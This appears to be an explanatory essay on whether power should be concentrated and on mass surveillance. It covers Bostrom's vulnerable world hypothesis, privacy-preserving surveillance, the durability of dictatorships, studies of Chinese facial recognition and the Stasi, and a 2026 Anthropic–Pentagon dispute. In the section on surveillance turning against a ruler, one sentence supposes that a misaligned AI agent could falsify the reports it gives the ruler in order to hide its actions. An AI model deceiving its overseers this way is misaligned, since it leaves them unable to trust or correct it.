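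The result depends on one person being able to do so much damage. Forethought considers this rather unlikely, since the others could demand guarantees before letting anyone leave the solar system. If there were only a 10% chance that a lone destroyer could succeed, 100,000 powerholders would do better than 10,000 (48% against 43%), and even 100 million would reach 45%.

### Where does the range of 10,000 to a million come from?

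The upper end of Forethought's range is roughly where larger groups stop improving the outcome in the first model and the model of shared goods. The lower end is where rare moral insights stop adding much and the harm from destroyers begins to outweigh further gains. Even a million people would be only about one in 8,000 of those alive today, so an extreme oligarchy would be acceptable judged by the models alone.

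Forethought's author thinks the best number is higher than the models suggest, because they leave out that concentrated power is unfair and that people who seize it illegally are likely to be worse than average. A modest amount of resources might also be enough to largely satisfy the right values, which would probably strengthen the case for including many different views.

The models also assume that powerholders differ from one another as much as two people picked at random from the world's population. Members of a group that seized power together would be much more alike. If powerholders came in like-minded groups of a hundred, a million powerholders would be only as diverse as 10,000 independent people.

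The exact range deserves little confidence because it depends on guesses about rates that nobody can measure. The contrast between very small groups and larger ones is more reliable. In the first table, increasing the number of powerholders from 100 to 10,000 adds 42 percentage points, while increasing it from 100,000 to a million adds nothing. For this reason, Forethought considers coups by small groups a more important danger than rising inequality that still leaves many people with some wealth. But if rivals are as common as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, that contrast has to come from shared goods and mutual criticism.

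### Trade and threats

People who want different things can often each get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want an ordinary utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take every other galaxy. Such deals are the main reason MacAskill raised his estimate of how good the future will be, if humanity survives, from under 1% to between 5% and 10% of what is possible.

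Trade works less well between people who all want as much as possible of different things. If two people each own a galaxy, the best they can do is fill both with something that each values almost as much as their own ideal, which at most doubles the value each had. A hundredfold gain would require something close to ideal for a hundred value systems at once. People with similar interests may have less to trade than people with different ones. Two believers who want the universe to worship different gods can't use the same temples, but either could make a deal with someone who cares mostly about nature.

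All this assumes that powerholders respect one another's property. In the first model, the rare bodhisattvas get half the value because they can buy distant galaxies that hardly anyone else wants. Under majority rule, voters could stop them from using those galaxies as they wished. A world with billions of powerholders could then do worse than the table shows, unless its constitution protected minorities.

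Extortion is a more serious problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless people who do care handed over their resources. If suffering counts a hundred times as heavily as an equal amount of happiness, using just 1% of all resources to carry out threats would outweigh the good from the other 99%. Even if nobody carried out a threat, the people with the best values might lose most of what they owned, because they would be less willing to make threats themselves. A sole ruler has no other powerholder to extort, so this consideration favours concentrated power. A government over many powerholders could outlaw extortion, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure everyone would agree to such a law or that it would last.

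### What if no values are the right ones?

Forethought's model defines the correct values as those its author would endorse after reflection. Someone with other values could use the same formula but would count different people as bodhisattvas. If one person in ten shares your deepest values, a few dozen powerholders will almost certainly include several who do, so you have little to gain from a larger group. If only one in ten million does, and rivals are just as rare, you keep gaining until tens of millions of people share power. The model works without a moral fact, but its answer then depends on whose values are used.

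It also treats diversity only as a way to find or fund something good. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) that a variety of moral outlooks is valuable in itself. If so, the gains from adding powerholders could continue past a million, and a universe one bodhisattva had filled according to a single plan would lack something valuable, however happy its inhabitants were.

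The time to act may be short. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues in its introduction that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion begins.

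## Is mass surveillance needed to prevent catastrophe?

If technology made mass destruction easy enough, a person could ruin the future without political power. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers how civilisation could survive an invention that let almost anyone destroy a city or start a deadly pandemic. Part of his answer is more surveillance than any state has ever achieved.

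### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, so only nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose instead anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have worked it out. Governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries either.

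The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent nearly all seriously illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
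- People and states have very varied motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half and stays that low for over a decade. Civilisation could recover from either.

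### Which dangers call for watching individuals?

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Example | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Policing of individuals |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use devastating weapons | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Many actors gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Global governance |
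| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth | People use a technology in good faith without knowing its danger | More caution |

In the "safe first strike" example, a new technology makes missile submarines easy to track. The side that attacked first could then destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons, so neither would dare to wait. A race to superintelligence could create a similar problem by rewarding carelessness. Watching ordinary citizens would prevent neither disaster. It would also do little about severe global warming, because governments can punish polluters afterwards and it would not matter if a few escaped.

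Only the need for global governance bears directly on whether the world should be unipolar, since several powers could each police their own people. But if one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that refused to police its people would endanger everyone. If each of 195 states independently had a 99% chance of setting up a good enough system, the chance that all of them would do so is only 14%, so somebody would have to pressure the states that didn't.

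In Bostrom's view, that authority would need only enough power to resolve the few conflicts that could devastate civilisation, so it would not have to be a full world government. Strong international institutions might have this power, or one superpower that could impose its will in an emergency. Two rival blocs that each policed half the world could also deal with dangerous individuals, but they would still have to fear each other's weapons. Stronger control at home might make wars between them worse, since the bloodiest wars in history depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

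### How reliable would the police have to be?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000 people. Even at one in ten million, there would be 800.

Suppose each of these people makes one attempt, and the police have a probability r of stopping each attempt, independently of the others. If there are n attempts, the chance that none succeeds is rⁿ. Stopping 99% of 800 attempts would still let through eight on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only 0.03%. The table shows how reliable interception must be to give the world various chances of stopping every attempt:

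| Share of people who would try | Number worldwide | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 99.991% | 99.9987% | 99.99987% |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 99.91% | 99.987% | 99.9987% |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 91.7% | 98.7% | 99.87% |

The police need to be this reliable only if a single success would be catastrophic for the whole world. If each success killed a million people, it would take 1,200 successes to kill 15% of humanity. With 8,000 attempts, the police could keep the death toll below that threshold by stopping just over 85% of them. With 800 attempts, the death toll would be 800 million even if the police stopped nobody, which is still below the threshold. The argument for nearly perfect surveillance is therefore much stronger for pathogens, which spread by themselves, than for bombs.

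False alarms are a problem too. If the system wrongly identified one innocent person in 10,000 as a plotter, it would accuse 800,000 innocent people, or a thousand for each of the 800 real plotters. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To stay within that limit, the system could wrongly identify no more than one innocent person in 100,000.

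### The high-tech panopticon

To illustrate very intensive surveillance, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyses the video and sound in real time and alerts a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station if it detects something suspicious. The officer can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government might use such a system.

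He calculates that if the price of the panopticon fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system would plausibly save money overall at that price by reducing ordinary crime, but he does not estimate what it would actually cost.

Bostrom also lists dangers. The panopticon could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could use it to control every part of life, and people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. Others might become bland and cautious because everything they said was recorded. Global governance would add the risk of a bad singleton.

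Bostrom argues that waiting for a black ball to appear before building a surveillance system could be too late, because a blogger could publish instructions for mass destruction within days of a scientific discovery, while a reliable system would take years to build. A government could instead build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it on fully.

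### What does Bostrom actually conclude?

Bostrom regards the hypothesis that the world is vulnerable as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the possibility gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. The more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger this reason becomes. He does not judge the overall balance and says little about the arguments against surveillance, which he considers well known.

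Readers often miss these qualifications. According to Futurism's *Big Brother*, Bostrom spoke at the TED conference of "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". The same article recommended a news story whose headline said he thinks mass surveillance might be the only way to save humanity. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a generally friendly comment, the astronomer Milan Ćirković also complains of misunderstandings. He reads Bostrom as proposing measures proportionate to the threat.

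The misreading is understandable, because Bostrom writes in his policy summary that civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with inventions like easy nukes. He also suggests that this capacity might be worth some extra risk of totalitarianism. But a general capacity means protection against dangers nobody has yet identified. For dangers people can foresee, he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories.

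### Do enough people want mass destruction?

Very few people want to destroy civilisation, and fewer still are competent enough to try. Some terrorists use violence to achieve other goals, so governments may be able to negotiate with or deter them. Mass killing already seems possible for a capable group, yet it remains rare. Perhaps it is harder than it looks, or existing precautions work better than people think.

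This record is reassuring about today's technology, but attackers would not need competence to use a black ball. Bostrom points out that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. As the table shows, if only eight people in the world were willing to release a pathogen that could kill billions, the police would still have to be 98.7% reliable to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. But that is a much easier standard than 99.9987%, and targeted investigation might come closer to meeting it.

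Another option is to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the risk by only 5–10%. Nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. It might take one or thousands. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one, a gap of 0.3 of a power of ten. If every power of ten is equally likely, halving prevents 10% of disasters when the possibilities cover three powers of ten, and 5% when they cover six.

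Ćirković is more hopeful about preventing people from becoming so embittered, but warns that surveillance could embitter more of them. He names this danger after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance drives more people to such hatred, which then seems to justify more surveillance.

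A novel is weak evidence that this would happen. By Bostrom's reasoning, even doubling the number of willing people would add only about 5–10% to the risk, so effective surveillance could still reduce the danger overall. The effect would be more serious if some of the embittered people worked inside the surveillance system, where they could let an attack through or use the system to cause harm.

### Could defences or controls on materials be enough?

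Better vaccines, masks and air filters could make a pathogen far less dangerous without anyone watching the public. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) explains that a technology's destructiveness depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is easier to deal with in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire service. Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that even under semi-anarchic conditions, people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable.

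Nobody can test either hypothesis properly, because both are about all possible future technologies. Nielsen also warns against trusting intuition. For example, Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer in the Second World War, said the atomic bomb would never go off, and he was speaking as an expert in explosives.

Defenders are at a disadvantage because an attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place, whereas a vaccine must reach people almost everywhere. People also have to manufacture and distribute a defence before anyone attacks, so discovering it at the same time as the weapon is not enough. Bostrom therefore favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, but he doubts that this would be enough if destruction remained much easier than defence for a long time.

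Ćirković would go further and map possible technologies in advance, so that people could identify and avoid lines of research that lead to black balls. But the map would also show malicious people where to look. Nielsen notes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to found what became the leading AI companies.

Some ways of controlling dangerous technology do not require cameras in people's homes. Controlling materials has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons, since no terrorist group is known to have obtained one. For biotechnology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers would not need their own synthesis machines. Governments could also screen staff, license amateur biologists and track important equipment.

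Keeping a technology difficult to use can greatly reduce the danger it poses. Suppose only 100,000 specialists could make a certain pathogen, and one person in a million would want to release it. If specialists were no more dangerous than anyone else, the chance that any of them would want to release it would be only about 10%. If everyone in the world could make it, about 8,000 people would want to release it. But specialists can be dangerous too. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

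Such controls would fail if the ingredients were as common as glass and batteries. They are also weaker when rules differ between countries, because a malicious person can go where the rules are loosest. Bostrom adds that biological information increasingly matters more than samples of dangerous organisms, and information is harder to restrict. Material controls could therefore make worldwide surveillance unnecessary for some of the dangers he imagines, but not all.

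### Could surveillance be the greater danger?

Rulers could abuse a panopticon to stay in power, and it might also increase the risk of catastrophe in other ways. If people trusted it too much, they might neglect vaccines and emergency planning, so a single failure of surveillance would do more damage. A state that feared change might suppress research that would have produced a defence. It might also develop dangerous weapons to protect its position. Bostrom himself mentions that a global authority could keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to build its own.

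The comparison depends heavily on how long each kind of harm would last. Suppose there is a 10% chance this century that someone will use a black ball to devastate civilisation, and that surveillance would reduce this to 5%. Suppose it would also raise the chance of a permanent world dictatorship by one percentage point. Surveillance would be worthwhile if the two outcomes were equally bad. But civilisation could recover from losing 15% of its people, and it could not recover from a permanent dictatorship. If the dictatorship were ten times as bad, surveillance would do twice as much harm as good. If the black ball would cause extinction, surveillance could again be worthwhile.

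Bostrom replies that refusing to build any surveillance system now might not prevent a dangerous one later. After a disaster, a frightened government might rush to build one with few safeguards, while a careful project begun in calmer times could make that unnecessary. This seems a good reason to design safeguards early, but it is a weaker reason to build the system, because a later government could inherit it and remove the safeguards.

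Nielsen is very reluctant to accept a panopticon but asks whether some form of surveillance could increase liberty. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet technology companies seem to have done much less harm than he would have expected. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of freedom and privacy. Most past systems had little outside oversight, which he finds encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try. But a government with the same data might be less restrained than the companies have been so far.

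### Revealing only the fact that is needed

A sniffer dog at an airport can detect explosives in a bag without revealing anything else inside it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog as an example of structured transparency, which a system has to the extent that it enforces agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. In a 2018 talk, *The future of surveillance*, co-author Ben Garfinkel had already explored how to increase the benefits of surveillance without increasing its drawbacks.

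Trask and colleagues identify three obstacles. First, people who receive a copy of information can usually do what they like with it. Second, it is hard to share one fact without sharing others. A driver's licence that proves its owner is old enough to enter a bar also shows the owner's name and address. Third, an overseer who checks for misuse may have to see everything, and someone then has to watch the overseer.

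Modern cryptography can reduce all three problems. Suppose a government wants to know whether anyone has ordered parts of a dangerous virus from several DNA companies, so that no single company would notice. The framework of Trask and colleagues has five components, which would apply as follows:

- Input privacy: computers compare the companies' encrypted order lists without anyone reading them.
- Output privacy: the result identifies only suspicious customers, and nobody can use it to work out what others ordered.
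- Input verification: the companies prove that their lists are genuine.
- Output verification: an auditor confirms that the program ran the permitted search, without seeing the orders.
- Flow governance: several independent bodies must agree before anyone can change the search.

If three companies had 10,000 customers each, an ordinary inspection could expose 30,000 people's orders, while the encrypted search might expose two people's. Some of these encryption methods were still slow in 2020, especially those that calculate directly on encrypted data.

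*Security without Dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) sketches a broader system for detecting plots such as bombings and bioterrorism. AI would search rich data inside a sealed computer system but could report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions, all about a particular case. Strong evidence would give them access to more information, much as a subpoena does today, and the most sensitive steps could require permission from several parties. Drexler acknowledges that larger systems would be more complex, have more points of attack and be harder to trust.

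Limiting how many people the AI could report would make mass persecution harder, but it conflicts with the need to catch nearly every plotter. Suppose the AI could report 10,000 people a year and there were 800 real plotters. To report them all within the limit, it could wrongly report at most about one innocent person in 870,000. A higher limit would allow more mistakes but also more abuse. Even with 10,000 reports, a government might be able to cripple a political opposition by identifying its organisers.

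Privacy technology does not determine what a surveillance system should look for. Trask and colleagues warn that someone could analyse people's online activity with perfect encryption and still use the results to manipulate them. If everyone who approves changes to the system answers to the same ruler, a search for bomb-makers could become a search for dissidents. Bostrom thinks surveillance that is both effective and somewhat resistant to abuse may be possible in principle, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

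The amount of raw data a surveillance system collects also matters. If every safeguard failed, a system that checks only DNA orders would still give a future dictator little information about political opponents, whereas cameras worn by everyone would expose almost everything people did.

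## Can surveillance make a regime permanent?

A government that builds a surveillance system to catch terrorists cannot choose who will run it fifty years later. If a dictator inherits the system, it might help the dictatorship last much longer than any before it. The worst case is stable totalitarianism, which 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes as a totalitarian regime that lasts many millennia or even forever.

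An ordinary dictator mostly wants people to stay out of politics, but totalitarian rulers such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao used terror to try to remake their subjects. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but that the main ones did not last very long. Ordinary dictatorships have been much more durable, so they may need less help from technology to survive.

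### What has ended dictatorships?

Dictatorships have ended for several reasons, often in combination, and AI surveillance would affect some of these much more than others:

| Cause | Example | Effect of AI surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Popular revolt | Iran, 1979 | Weakens it greatly |
| Defection by officials or officers | Portugal, 1974 | Weakens it, if the people who run the system stay loyal |
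| Succession | Spain after Franco | Leaves it mostly alone |
| Defeat by outsiders | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Leaves it alone |
| Economic failure | The Soviet Union in the 1980s | Leaves it alone or makes it worse |

A revolt usually needs organisers, and AI makes them easier to find. Suppose 20 people are building a protest movement, and discovering any one of them exposes the rest. If the police have a 0.5% chance of discovering each person each month, the group has a 55% chance of lasting six months. If AI raises the monthly chance to 5%, the group's chance falls to 0.2%.

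Surveillance is less effective against a crowd that gathers with little planning. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. A ruler with a million people in the streets needs soldiers or machines that will obey him, not more information.

A coup involves fewer people than a revolt, and a ruler could have AI follow every general's calls, payments and meetings. But Caplan thinks the real threat to a totalitarian regime is the official who has secretly stopped believing in it and behaves like everyone else until he has power. Cameras would not expose him, though reliable lie detection or brain scans might. Caplan also worries that a regime could use genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of the ruling party.

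Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their regimes softened soon afterwards. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming. Both reformers had plenty of police and informers. A leader who inherits a perfect surveillance system can use it to protect reforms as easily as to prevent them.

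80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator might instead leave instructions with an AI that controls the army and the police. That could remove the problem of succession, but this form of lock-in would require far more than surveillance.

Economic failure has brought down fewer regimes than people assume. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and that reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, totalitarian policies ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for them.

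### Why do outside rivals matter so much?

Caplan expects better surveillance to make dissent easier to root out, but doubts that it would make totalitarianism last longer. After Stalin's death, the Soviet regime needed to jail only a few thousand dissidents a year to keep the population afraid. The regime had more trouble finding leaders who still believed in it than controlling its subjects.

Those leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the world, as Albania did under communism, but then it struggles to borrow foreign ideas and may eventually fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk to themselves. If it stays open enough to keep up, its future leaders learn how other people live. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A world government would escape it, because it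 could stagnate safely and its officials would have no better country to compare it with.

The dilemma would disappear if every power were totalitarian, like the three superstates in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because none would make the others look bad and each would have to keep pace only with other stagnant societies. Caplan thinks such a world would also be more stable than the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. A multipolar world therefore protects against permanent tyranny mainly if at least one power remains free, though each additional independent country helps because it might be the one that liberalises.

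North Korea is a difficult case for this theory. The regime has lasted since 1948 beside a South Korea that became far richer and freer, and it has survived a famine and two successions from father to son. Its nuclear weapons now help to deter the invasion that a stagnant state would otherwise have to fear. Free neighbours seem to make a totalitarian regime less stable, but they do not reliably end it.

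AI could also weaken the dilemma. A regime whose own AI did most of its research would need foreign ideas less, so it could close its borders without falling as far behind. It would still need advanced chips, which no country can easily produce alone.

Unlike Orwell's superstates, a world dictatorship would have no foreign enemy. When Caplan posted a summary of his chapter on Econlib (2005), one reader argued that governments already disregard constitutional limits readily and would do so even more if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Another replied that without an enemy abroad, a would-be despot would have no excuse for taking extraordinary powers. But an internal enemy might also serve as an excuse, just as Stalin relied heavily on imaginary plots to justify his purges.

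### How likely is a permanent regime?

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. These figures imply that he thought a single world state had at most a 20% chance of forming, since a higher chance would by itself push the total above 5%. The 250-fold difference between the two cases reflects his judgment of how much rivals matter and does not come from data.

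80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century:

- a 25% chance that technology will make it possible for a regime to entrench itself permanently
- a 25% chance that a leader or group will try
- a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed

The result is about 0.3%. If the risk stayed at that level for ten centuries, it would total about 3%, close to Caplan's figure, though the two estimates define the outcome differently.

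The last guess, 5%, is the hardest to defend. 80,000 Hours makes it low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, but there would be much less resistance if one power had already disarmed everyone else. Raising the guess to 50% would raise the total to 3%. The calculation also requires the regime to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, so it seems to leave out another case in the same profile, in which a regime makes itself permanent in one large country with technology it has bought, copied or stolen.

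### What happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition?

Caplan wrote before police had AI that could recognise faces in a crowd. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested how this technology affects unrest in China. They found 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 in a database of events extracted from news articles. They also collected 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition companies and public security agencies, most importantly local police forces.

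They first asked whether unrest leads to purchases of facial recognition. They compared each prefecture, a large unit of Chinese local government, with itself over time, and adjusted for changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher just before the unrest.

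Something else, such as rapid economic change, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that depended on the weather. If people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a given prefecture has a protest on the same day, but the storm gives the police no reason to buy software. Unrest that the weather helped to produce increased purchases even more, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

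Finding out whether the purchases worked is harder, because police buy more facial recognition where there has been unrest. A simple comparison could therefore make the technology look as if it causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead tested whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where police had already bought more facial recognition. One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects competent local governments that like new technology.

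The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the basic version of the analysis, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The unrest data also come from news reports, so police who kept protests out of the news could appear to have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for more and less politically sensitive types of event.

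Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that facial recognition keeps the Chinese government in power. Protests that a thunderstorm can prevent are probably not very determined, and many local protesters want unpaid wages or a change of policy rather than a new government. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data end in 2020, and an AI that could read and understand everyone's messages might be much more effective than software that matches faces.

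Two other results bear on how long such a regime might last. Police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks, which is a small sign that AI can reduce the number of people whose loyalty a regime needs. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, companies had also released about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and become three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments can therefore buy tools that Chinese spending on repression helped to fund.

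### What else does surveillance change?

Surveillance may also affect how well a ruler treats people who never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that a ruler who does not know who his opponents are has to keep everyone fairly content, but once he can identify them, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone content.

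East Germany's experience suggests that dense surveillance can do lasting damage without saving the regime. In 1989 the Stasi had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. The government still fell, after Hungary opened its border with Austria and the Soviet Union declined to send in troops. The Stasi could do little about either decision because both were made abroad.

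In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch studied the lasting effects of Stasi informers. They compared neighbouring counties on either side of administrative district borders, because the Stasi recruited more heavily in some districts than in others. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed and less likely to be self-employed.

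Distrust of this kind could help a dictator, because strangers who suspect one another are slow to organise. It could also make the country poorer and weaker than its rivals. Which effect matters more probably depends on whether the regime has any rivals.

### Could the system turn against the ruler?

Subordinates' fear can keep a ruler from learning what he needs to know. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan attributes such blunders partly to the danger of delivering bad news in a totalitarian state, where a warning of disaster can sound like disloyalty.

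AI could solve part of this problem, since satellites can measure a harvest without asking a frightened official. But people who know that a machine is listening will lie to it too. The ruler could know a great deal about crops and traffic but very little about what his subjects would do in a crisis. His mistakes would be most dangerous to him if he had rivals. Hitler's declaration of war on the United States helped to destroy his regime, but a world dictator who made terrible decisions would face no foreign power that could invade.

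The people who run the surveillance are another danger to the ruler. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot the country's dictator, Park Chung-hee, at a dinner. A modern security chief with access to every official's messages could also blackmail the ruler's allies or delete the evidence of his own plot. Rulers often guard against this by having several agencies watch one another, and AI might let them do so with fewer people. But a ruler who cannot read the software's code would still have to trust the people who maintain it.

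AI agents could do the surveillance and maintenance instead, but a misaligned agent could use the reports the ruler relies on to hide what it is doing.

Even an honest system would make mistakes about the elite. Suppose it screens 10,000 senior officials, ten of whom are plotting, and that it catches every plotter but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The ruler then has about 110 suspects, about 100 of them loyal. If he removes them all, he loses many capable people and gives the rest a reason to fear him. Stalin's purge of the Red Army in the late 1930s removed thousands of officers a few years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

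None of these problems has to bring a regime down, but they make permanence less likely, because a regime can last for thousands of years only if it never makes a fatal error in handling any of them.

### Can surveillance slow social change in a democracy?

People who think someone may be watching often avoid lawful behaviour that could look suspicious. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Jonathon Penney measured one in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), which compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013. That month, the press published Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance by the American National Security Agency. Views dropped immediately, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. Reading these articles was legal, and the readers had no particular reason to expect punishment.

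The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *Data and Goliath* (2015) that surveillance can hinder moral progress. Gay relationships and cannabis were illegal in much of the United States for decades. People broke these laws in private, others gradually noticed that little harm resulted, and opinion changed before the law did. If the police had been able to enforce the old laws perfectly, hardly anyone would have seen what the alternative was like.

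Small changes in enforcement can add up over the years such a process takes. A couple with a 1% chance of being caught each year has about a 10% chance of being caught within ten years. If better surveillance raises the yearly chance to 50%, the couple will almost certainly be caught in that time.

Perfect enforcement could sometimes make bad laws easier to repeal. Many bad laws survive because the authorities rarely apply them, and voters might quickly repeal a law that put their own children in prison. This effect is strongest when a large part of the population breaks the law. It offers little protection to a small, unpopular minority, which is also the group that most needs privacy while it tries to persuade everyone else.

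Penney's data show that people read less about a sensitive subject, which falls far short of showing that surveillance stops a society from changing its mind. But if Schneier is right, a democracy could entrench some of its moral mistakes without a dictator and without anyone intending it.

### What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

Democracies can restrain surveillance through their courts, and perhaps through companies that refuse to supply the technology. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested both. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to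 use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also thought Claude was not reliable enough for either use. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, and that a company's executives should have no veto over military operations.

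On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3.

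Judge Rita Lin suspended these measures on March 26, and the government appealed in April, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems.

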